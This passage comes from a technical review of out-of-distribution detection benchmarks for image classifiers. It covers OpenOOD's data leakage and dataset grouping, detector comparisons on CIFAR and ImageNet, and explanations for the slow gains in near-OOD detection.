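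The most serious flaw affected the three methods that train on extra OOD images. Version 1 gave them the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, but Tiny ImageNet was also a near-OOD test set for both CIFAR benchmarks. The classifier could therefore learn in training to reject the same classes it had to reject in the test. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on version 1, later admitted that this overlap had silently turned detection into a trivial supervised classification problem.

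Two of the three methods did badly, even though the overlap would be expected to inflate their scores. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give flat predictions on the extra images, had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for MSP. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, against 77.1% for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues noted that some of the Tiny ImageNet images were not OOD and that they had not tuned the methods for such data. They concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary.

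That conclusion did not hold in version 1.5, which used a cleaner set of extra images. Outlier Exposure scored 94.8% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the highest score in the main table for that benchmark, and 88.3% for CIFAR-100, more than seven points above the best post-hoc detector.

### Version 1.5: separate images for training, tuning and testing

Version 1.5 appeared in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published it in a journal in 2024. It drops the defect and split-class benchmarks and MNIST as an ID dataset, and focuses on four standard benchmarks. ImageNet-200, the only new ID dataset, has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes and takes less compute to run. Two further benchmarks repeat the ImageNet tests with covariate-shifted images added to the ID data.

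| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for training | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | part of OpenImage-O |
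| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none | part of OpenImage-O |

The protocol requires the OOD classes used for training, tuning and testing to be disjoint. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues built the OOD training set from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, then removed 203 that were relevant to CIFAR, which left 597. They provided no such set for ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test sets and no method that trains on OOD data had succeeded at that scale.

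Tuning also needs ID images, so Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The software tries several settings for each post-hoc detector, keeps the one with the best AUROC on the tuning images, and runs the final test once with it. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three separately trained ResNet-18 networks. On ImageNet-1K, the post-hoc detectors all use a single standard downloadable ResNet-50 with 76.18% classification accuracy, so those scores have no estimate of variation between training runs.

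The tuning images for ImageNet are a weak point. They are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets. The dataset was collected without a predefined list of classes, so it is hard to guarantee that the two parts share no classes. Even if they share none, they have the same source and selection procedure. Settings chosen on the tuning images may therefore suit far-OOD images better than near-OOD ones.

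Version 1.5 also excludes the resized images with artefacts, as well as ImageNet-O, whose filtering Zhang and colleagues considered another source of bias. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Each near-OOD group contains at least one dataset from the same source as the ID images, which keeps the covariate shift small.

Version 1 had counted ID images as the positives for FPR@95, so its FPR@95 figures are not comparable with those of version 1.5.

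### Sorting ImageNet's test sets by difficulty

In version 1, the far-OOD group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. The other four sets were Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by difficulty. They moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group and formed the near group from SSB-hard (the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) and NINCO.

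The choice of groups has a large effect on the results. The table shows AUROC on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 in both versions.

| Detector | Version 1, near | Version 1, far | Version 1.5, near | Version 1.5, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.3% | 86.2% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ReAct | 79.3% | 95.2% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ViM | 79.9% | 98.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.8% | 98.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

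The nearest-neighbour detector beat MSP by 11.5 points on near-OOD images in version 1 of OpenOOD, but trailed it by almost five in version 1.5. Part of the early lead came from ImageNet-O, whose construction disadvantages MSP. It also came from counting iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, because newer detectors had improved a great deal on at least these two. Version 1.5 moved them to the far group, leaving near-OOD datasets on which detectors had improved little.

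Sorting by difficulty therefore creates part of the gap between the groups. It also accounts for part of the slower progress on near-OOD images up to 2023, because a set on which detectors had improved a lot was more likely to count as easy. The sorting cannot affect the results of later detectors, so those results are better evidence.

A different measurement gives some support to OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD groups. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a ResNet-50's loss curves around its trained weights for each set of images. A larger value means the loss is more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their measure of the sharpest curvature was 702 for ordinary ImageNet images. It was 1,105 for SSB-hard and 1,236 for NINCO, the near-OOD sets, and 1,476 for Textures, 1,520 for OpenImage-O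 and 2,920 for iNaturalist, the far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues did not use this quantity to sort the datasets, yet the values for both near-OOD sets are closer to ImageNet's than those for any far-OOD set.

The near-OOD and far-OOD groups are not clearly separated, however. NINCO's total curvature, which sums over all directions instead of taking the sharpest, is 5% below OpenImage-O's but 39% above SSB-hard's. MSP's AUROC is 72.1% on SSB-hard, 79.9% on NINCO and 82.4% on Textures. By both measures, NINCO is closer to the nearest far-OOD dataset than to SSB-hard, the other near-OOD dataset.

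### The gap between near and far in numbers

AUROC is an awkward scale for measuring progress, because it cannot exceed 100%. Going from 95% to 97% takes a much larger improvement in the separation of the scores than going from 75% to 77%. If the ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the distance between their means in standard deviations, called $d'$, is a fairer measure. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, which gives

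$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Real scores are not exactly normal and their spreads differ, so the $d'$ values in the table are only a rough guide. The AUROC values are those of Zhang and colleagues for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

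| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near $d'$ | Far $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% | 0.83 | 2.05 |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 1.06 | 2.16 |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% | 1.10 | 2.43 |
| ASH, network trained with AugMix | 82.16% | 96.05% | 1.30 | 2.48 |

ASH, the best post-hoc detector, beat MSP by about 2 AUROC points on near-OOD images and by 10.5 on far-OOD images. On the $d'$ scale, its gain was 0.10 on near-OOD images and 0.95 on far-OOD images, more than nine times as large. ViM scored lower than MSP on near-OOD images but much higher on far-OOD images. Besides MSP, 18 post-hoc detectors have ImageNet-1K results. Of these, 14 beat MSP on far-OOD images, but only six beat it on near-OOD images.

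The near-OOD average also combines two datasets with different results. In OpenOOD's per-dataset figures, reprinted by Park and colleagues, ASH's AUROC was higher than MSP's by 0.8 points on SSB-hard and 3.5 on NINCO, compared with far-OOD gains of 8.4 on OpenImage-O, 8.7 on iNaturalist and 14.5 on Textures. The small gain on SSB-hard is hard to interpret because an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet-1K object in 41.6% of its images. NINCO's images were checked by hand, so its gain, less than half that on any far-OOD set, is better evidence that ASH helped less on similar-looking classes.

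AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends each training image with altered versions of itself, changed the pattern, although its makers did not design it for OOD detection. With ASH as the detector, training with AugMix raised near-OOD $d'$ by 0.20, twice the gain from replacing MSP with ASH, but raised far-OOD $d'$ by only 0.05. With MSP as the detector, AugMix added about 1.5 points of AUROC on both groups. The best near-OOD AUROC that Zhang and colleagues reported for ImageNet-1K was 82.16%.

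Detectors usually have a higher AUROC on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, but some showed the reverse on CIFAR-100. MSP scored 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD ones. It did best on Tiny ImageNet (82.1%) and worst on the handwritten digits of MNIST (76.1%). The energy score also did slightly better on near-OOD images, with 80.9% against 79.8%. Detectors that use the network's features did better on far-OOD images. For example, ViM scored 75.0% on near-OOD images and 81.7% on far-OOD ones, and Relative Mahalanobis scored 80.2% and 82.9%.

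Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR datasets by content, which does not guarantee that far-OOD images are easier to detect than near-OOD ones. A classifier can still give high confidence to an image that looks nothing like its training data, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found when they fed noise to a digit classifier. On ImageNet, a dataset of such images would probably have been placed in the near-OOD group, so the benchmark could not show that far-OOD images are sometimes hard to detect.

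### No detector won everywhere

The detectors' ranking depends heavily on the ID dataset. The table gives near-OOD AUROC on the four standard benchmarks. RotPred is a training method that adds a second output that predicts an image's rotation.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 76.02% |
| MaxLogit | 87.52% | 81.05% | 82.90% | 76.46% |
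| Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 80.18% | 81.57% | 71.10% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 80.77% | 81.87% | 77.38% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.20% | 82.38% | 78.17% |
| RotPred | 92.68% | 76.43% | 81.59% | 76.52% |

CIFAR-10 results were a poor guide to choosing a detector for ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour detector was the best post-hoc detector on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but fell five points behind MSP on ImageNet-1K. ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K but almost 13 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10.

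On ImageNet-200, temperature scaling was the only one of the 19 other post-hoc detectors to beat the 2016 baseline, MSP, on near-OOD images, by 0.35 points. Temperature scaling is a slight adjustment of MSP that divides all the logits by a constant before computing the same confidence. This is evidence that the weak near-OOD results did not depend on one particular network, though it comes from the same two near-OOD datasets as the ImageNet-1K results.

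Methods that change the training did best on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, RotPred and LogitNorm, which trains with normalised logits, beat every post-hoc detector by about two points on near-OOD images and about three on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, no training method tested matched ASH on near-OOD or far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these methods may need larger networks or longer training at that scale. The ImageNet-1K comparison leaves out three of them, CSI, VOS and NPOS, because the available hardware could not run them.

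Extra OOD images in training helped mainly when they resembled the test images. Outlier Exposure scored 88.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 because it trained on ImageNet classes much like those of Tiny ImageNet. On the far-OOD digits and textures it scored 81.4%, below several methods that used no outliers. Keeping the training and test outlier classes disjoint prevents the direct leak of version 1, but the training outliers still resemble the test images more than they would resemble the unknown images a deployed system would meet.

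Detectors also differ in speed and storage. With a ResNet-50 and batches of 200 images, MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct took barely longer than the classifier alone, while ASH, RotPred and the nearest-neighbour detector could take orders of magnitude longer. The nearest-neighbour detector must also store the features of the training images, which Zhang and colleagues consider a privacy risk. Few papers had reported running times or storage needs.

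### Adding shifted images of known classes

The full-spectrum benchmarks keep the same OOD images but add three sets of covariate-shifted images to the ID side. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, and OpenOOD samples 10,000 of them across 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains known classes in other styles, such as drawings. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs of the original classes.

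Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points for most methods. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%, and SHE, which compares an image with a stored template for each class, dropped from 73.8% to 61.2%. MOS, Huang and Li's detector, which sorts the classes into groups, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Far-OOD detection also got worse, with MSP falling from 85.2% to 72.3%.

The averages understate how badly the detectors did on the shifted images. The AUROC over the combined ID side is the average of the AUROCs on the ordinary and the shifted images, weighted by the number of each. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so there are 50,000 shifted images and 45,000 ordinary ones. For MSP on near-OOD images, the AUROC on the shifted images alone is therefore

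$$\frac{95 \times 60.79 - 45 \times 76.02}{50} \approx 47\%.$$

This is slightly worse than guessing. Given a corrupted or redrawn picture of a known class and a clean photograph of an unknown class, the detector will misidentify which one is unknown more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a failure because a person labelling dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. They add that systems often withhold an answer when the detector flags an image, so false alarms on shifted images waste any ability the classifier has to handle them. However, the ResNet-50 classified only 54.35% of the combined ID images correctly. Flagging a drawing that the classifier would have mislabelled prevents a wrong answer, but the full-spectrum test counts the flag as an error. The test is right for judging whether an image shows a new class, but less suited to judging whether to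 trust the classifier's answer.

Data augmentation also improved full-spectrum near-OOD detection. AugMix raised SHE's score from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best of any combination, while MSP gained only 2.4 points. No augmentation clearly helped on full-spectrum far-OOD images, and Zhang and colleagues did not determine why.

### The leaderboard and later ResNet-50 records

Version 1.5 includes an evaluator that runs the whole protocol on a user's network with a few lines of code, and an online leaderboard that ranks the results. Zhang and colleagues said they would maintain both and invited other researchers to submit entries. They also planned a second major version covering object detection, image segmentation and text.

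The next gains on the ResNet-50 came from two techniques in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023). SCALE is a post-hoc method that rescales the network's activations and then computes the energy score, without reducing classification accuracy. ISH applies scaling during training to give more weight to samples with more distinct ID characteristics. Online rankings of published results list SCALE's near-OOD AUROC as 81.36% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 84.01% after ISH training, and its far-OOD AUROC as 96.53% and 96.79%, respectively.

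The 84.01% figure calls for caution because *AdaSCALE* (2025), which proposes a successor to SCALE, reports only 76.41% on near-OOD images for SCALE with an ISH-trained ResNet-50. That is 7.6 points below the ranked figure and also below the 81.36% for SCALE without ISH. The far-OOD result, 95.62%, was only about a point lower than the ranked one. The two tests may have used different trained networks or settings. The near-OOD difference is more than three times the gain from MSP to ASH.

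AdaSCALE improved on SCALE's near-OOD AUROC by 5.82% in that test. This must be a relative improvement, because the paper also gives a 20.46% reduction in a far-OOD error rate that was only 20.77% before. The near-OOD AUROC was therefore about 80.9%. These detectors had gained little robustness to covariate shift, since SCALE's near-OOD score in the full-spectrum setting of the same test was 48.40%.

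Even if the 84.01% is right, it corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.41, less than the 1.48 that MSP, the simplest detector, reached on far-OOD images with the same architecture.

Papers from 2026 still use the OpenOOD datasets. Park and colleagues, who measured the curvature of the datasets, also turned curvature into a detector called FOLD. It computes the curvature of the energy function with respect to the features, after partly removing differences in the features' overall size. Let $p_k$ be the probability the network gives to class $k$ after this adjustment, and $w_k$ the weights that its last layer uses for that class. Working out the second derivative gives

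$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2.$$

FOLD's score is the variance of the class weights under the predicted probabilities. It is near zero when the network is sure of one class. If two lookalike dog breeds have similar weights, splitting the probability between them raises the score only a little, while splitting it between a dog and a teapot raises it more. FOLD can therefore avoid some of the false alarms that MSP raises for ordinary images of easily confused classes.

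The gain on near-OOD images was again small. Combined with ReAct, FOLD scored 74.45% on SSB-hard and 83.45% on NINCO. Its average of 78.95% was 0.8 points above that of ASH, a 2022 method, but its far-OOD average was 1.6 points below ASH's. FOLD does not set a near-OOD record for the ResNet-50, because SCALE and ISH have higher listed scores. Park and colleagues did not compare FOLD with either method.

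Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, also use OpenOOD's near-OOD, far-OOD and full-spectrum test sets, but with large pretrained transformers instead of a ResNet-50. Unlike OpenOOD v1.5, they count ID images as positives for FPR@95. They also describe ImageNet-200 as the first 200 classes of ImageNet-1K, although OpenOOD's version has the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Neither difference affects their AUROC figures on ImageNet-1K, but their FPR@95 figures are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

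## 2022–2025: why near-OOD scores rose more slowly

The way ImageNet's OOD sets were sorted by difficulty and the ID images in SSB-hard explain only part of the slower progress on near-OOD images. Researchers have looked for other causes in the detectors, how classifiers learn, the choice of test images and the task itself. Several of these could contribute at once.

### Detectors that react to appearance

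Ahmed and Courville had objected that a detector can score highly on cross-dataset tests by reacting to the source of the images. This helps little on near-OOD images, which often share the source and look of the ID images. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by comparing results on ImageNet-OOD, their set of new classes from the same source as ImageNet-1K, with results on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from Flickr. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROC over the networks.

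Another test used the drawings and other renditions of known classes in ImageNet-R as the ID images. A detector of new classes should give these images lower OOD scores than it gives the photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
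| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH (variant B) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH scored 5.5 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 lower on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's advantage over MSP fell from 4.3 points to zero. The largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD was 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine, which compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class's weights. In the last column, MSP scored highest, but every detector was below 50%, so each was more likely to flag a drawing of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one.

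A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the problem. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with about 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier was still 98% confident, and MSP ranked the new image as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

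One likely reason is that the energy score, unlike the softmax output, depends on the overall level of the logits, which a change of framing can lower. This dependence also gives the energy score its advantage on far-OOD images.

ImageNet-R might be further from ImageNet-1K than ImageNet-OOD is, so Yang and colleagues controlled for distance. They measured how far each image lies from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on PASS, a replacement for ImageNet built from other web photographs. They divided both datasets into 100 subsets by this distance and computed an AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images for each subset. More distant subsets were easier to detect. At equal distance, however, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the ImageNet-R images better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and the 95% confidence intervals for the intercepts of the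 two regression lines did not overlap.

The ImageNet-OOD paper also tested detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so every detector should score 50%. The detectors did score near 50% on the ImageNet-OOD dataset, but they tended to flag blurred photographs as OOD and to accept noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images as ID. This is good evidence that the scores depend on low-level image statistics, but weaker evidence about trained networks, on which detectors tend to flag ImageNet-R images as OOD.

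Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar pattern with other test images. They used the Semantic Shift Benchmark to change only the classes, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R to change only the appearance. In their tests, a detector should flag images with changed appearance, whereas in the full-spectrum benchmarks it should accept them. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 with standard training.

| Detector | ImageNet-C (corrupted) | ImageNet-R (drawings etc.) | New classes, easy split | New classes, hard split |
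|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63% | 80.53% | 80.16% | 75.01% |
| MaxLogit | 67.92% | 86.71% | 80.28% | 75.05% |
| Energy | 68.05% | 87.04% | 79.76% | 74.96% |

Replacing MSP with energy raised AUROC by 6.5 points on drawings but changed it by less than half a point on new classes. Wang and colleagues recommend MaxLogit and energy as the most reliable rules for both appearance shifts and new classes, but almost all the support for this in their results comes from the appearance shifts.

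Even MaxLogit's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet-OOD came from ranking misclassified ID images higher, not from detecting more new classes. Yang and colleagues compared its rankings with those of MSP and found that the ImageNet-OOD images had almost the same ranks under both. Ranking the misclassified images higher helps if the aim is to find new classes, but it hurts a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer. When the task was to separate correctly classified images from everything else, MSP scored 86.9% and MaxLogit 84.1%.

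Sensitivity to appearance explains why the gains were larger on far-OOD sets, but not why near-OOD detection is hard. Even MSP, the detector least affected by appearance, was almost five points worse on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O.

### Familiar features and missing ones

A classifier may be unable to detect what is new in an image because it has no feature for it. Dietterich and Guyer proposed something close to this in *The familiarity hypothesis* (2022). As Wang and colleagues summarize it, networks respond to a lack of familiarity, meaning that an unknown image fails to trigger the activations that known classes do.

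Suppose a network computes its "dog" logit by adding 4 for fur, 4 for a snout and 4 for four legs. A dog in full view gets 12, and a house number gets 0. A fox also gets 12, because the network has no unit that detects a bushy tail and lowers the "dog" logit. A dog half hidden behind a sofa gets 4 or 8. A detector that uses the largest logit will therefore reject the house number, accept the fox, and rate the half-hidden dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution than the fox.

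The evidence from Wang and colleagues partly fits this account. They projected features into two dimensions and found that ID images had longer feature vectors than unknown ones, both for CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of bird species. Activation therefore drops even for unknown birds, so familiarity is still informative when the classes are similar. They also recorded the largest activation after each block of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Activations for the other six classes were similar to those for the known classes in the early blocks and differed only in later ones, whereas activations for SVHN differed from the start.

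Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested directly whether the features contain the missing information. In their simplest experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used dogs as the OOD class. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 53.7%.

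A three-class network is an extreme case, because a network with a thousand classes has to learn many more distinctions. For ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues therefore trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD images using the features of two ResNets and two Vision Transformers. The oracle learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector has, so its score approximates the best any detector could do with those features. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID images.

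They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier, or one that also uses earlier layers, might find information that a linear classifier on the last features misses. The test is also biased toward underestimating this error, because the oracle trains on images from the same OOD set it is tested on and can learn that set's peculiarities.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also found that the detector could not pick out some features that were present. They computed the main directions of variation (the principal components) in the ID and OOD features together, kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 for each OOD set, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

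A calculation shows why extra directions hurt near-OOD images most. Suppose that ID features are independent and normal with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and that OOD features differ only by a shift of total length $\delta$. The squared distance from the ID mean then averages $d$ for ID images and $d + \delta^2$ for OOD images, with variances $2d$ and $2d + 4\delta^2$. If we treat both as roughly normal,

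$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d + 4\delta^2}}\right).$$

| Shift $\delta$ | 32 directions | 2,048 directions (as in a ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 57% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A shift of 4 is easy to detect in 32 directions, but random variation hides it in 2,048, where a shift of 20 is still detectable. If near-OOD images differ from ID images in a few subtle ways and far-OOD images in many obvious ones, distance-based detectors will do well only on the far-OOD images, as ViM and the nearest-neighbour detector did on ImageNet-1K.

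Networks that learn from broader data should have more of the missing features. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, separates ID from OOD images well even without fine-tuning on the ID data. Li and colleagues also found that scale helps, but that results on ImageNet-OOD improve very slowly with it. With the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle still had an error of more than 5 points of AUROC.

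### Detection that follows accuracy

Vaze and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks that classify known classes more accurately are also better at rejecting unknown ones. They first tested this on the small class-split benchmarks common in open-set recognition, using a standard classifier and two versions of ARPL, an open-set method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space as far from that class as possible. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across all methods and datasets.

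Part of that correlation probably comes from the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to separate, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. The ImageNet results are better evidence because they all use the same dataset. Across several families of networks, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

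OpenOOD compared post-hoc detectors for ImageNet-1K on a single ResNet-50. If near-OOD detection depends mainly on the classifier's accuracy, new scoring rules for that network could not have raised near-OOD scores much. The higher correlation on the hard split fits this explanation.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

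$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A classifier with lower test error is not necessarily better at detecting unknown classes by their low confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. With unlimited data it therefore leads to a calibrated classifier, and lower test error should bring a classifier closer to that ideal. But calibration only concerns averages over images from the ID distribution, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still be 99% confident on every photograph of an unknown class.

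Later studies support the link between ID accuracy and OOD detection, within limits. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that ID classification and unsupervised OOD detection improve together in CLIP models, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.92 on four benchmarks. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was almost linearly related to accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, but the relation was much looser above that. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K gained a lot of AUROC with hardly any change in accuracy, because ImageNet-OOD's classes come from ImageNet-21K. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same exception for a pretrained Vision Transformer.

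The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025), which found that the newer, more accurate pretrained weights in the torchvision library were significantly worse at OOD detection than the older ones. The paper analysed the largest logits of ID and OOD images and traced the drop to the data augmentations in the newer training recipes. Two remedies, one applied after training and one during it, improved detection while keeping accuracy high, so higher accuracy does not have to come with worse detection.

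Wang and colleagues also report that the link is positive on small datasets and negative on large ones. Their experiment with Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, shows how a training recipe can break the link. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without Mixup and ran two tests. The first used all of CIFAR-10 as ID data and six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes, as OOD data. The second averaged results over four open-set tests with unknown classes from CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet.

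| Training and detector | Six other datasets | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 93.41% | 88.90% |
| Mixup, MSP | 87.82% | 89.11% |
| Ordinary, MaxLogit | 94.38% | 90.32% |
| Mixup, MaxLogit | 86.57% | 90.65% |
| Ordinary, energy | 94.53% | 90.34% |
| Mixup, energy | 83.48% | 90.59% |

Mixup raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%, but AUROC on the six other datasets fell by 6 to 11 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that blended labels spread the network's confidence over two classes and so lower its largest activations. Open-set scores, however, rose slightly, as did accuracy in each of those tests. On this evidence, detection still improves with accuracy when the new classes look similar to the training classes, but not when the images look different.

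That might also help resolve conflicting findings on label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence. Vaze and colleagues list it among the changes that improved both accuracy and open-set detection on Tiny ImageNet. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it raised accuracy but always worsened OOD detection, and that stronger smoothing did more harm. Both could be right if smoothing mostly harms detection of images from other datasets, but nobody has settled this with a test on the same networks.

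### Methods designed and tuned on far-OOD images

Many detectors have a setting, such as the activation cap in ReAct or the share of activations that ASH removes. Researchers who tune it on textures, scenes and plants will get a value that suits those images, and will tend to publish the ideas that worked on them. Even in OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tuned the ImageNet detectors on part of a far-OOD set.

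A detector's best setting depends on the OOD images. Wang and colleagues found this for ReAct's cap, and Li and colleagues found it for the choice of feature directions. With a small Vision Transformer, using the 32 principal components that best separated ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD improved the Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-OOD but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A detector tuned on Textures should likewise do worse on ImageNet-OOD.

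Settings that work on one network can also fail on another. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, which used each detector's originally published settings, ReAct trailed MSP by 16 points. In OpenOOD, with settings chosen for one ResNet-50, it led MSP by 1.4 points on near-OOD images. The test sets differ too, but the 17-point gap between these results suggests that much of ReAct's failure came from applying one configuration to 13 networks.

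Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on extra OOD images, is a clearer case. Wang and colleagues found that it raised MaxLogit's average AUROC from 94.38% to 98.58% on their six cross-dataset tests for CIFAR-10. The extra images were 300,000 general photographs that resembled the test images. Outlier Exposure did not reliably help on ImageNet. The table shows MaxLogit's AUROC there for a ResNet-50 trained with either Places or YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs, as the extra data.

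| Training | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Birds, easy | Birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.28% | 75.05% | 88.29% | 79.33% |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.42% | 75.58% | 79.16% | 73.83% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.37% | 72.55% | 75.19% | 70.28% |

To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured the average distance in feature space between each OOD test image and its nearest neighbours among the extra training images. Outlier Exposure performed worse as this distance increased, so training on landscape photographs, for example, does little to help a network detect an unknown species of warbler.

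Tuning can explain only part of the slower rise. MaxLogit and the plain energy score have nothing to tune, yet they too gained about three points on OpenImage-O and less than one on ImageNet-OOD. Researchers in open-set recognition also designed their methods on similar-looking classes, and ARPL was among the best of those methods. On the hard ImageNet split, however, Wang and colleagues' version of ARPL scored 74.60% with MaxLogit, compared with 75.05% for ordinary training. If the right test images were all that was needed to improve near-OOD detection, that work should have produced more improvement.

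### What can be learned from ID images alone

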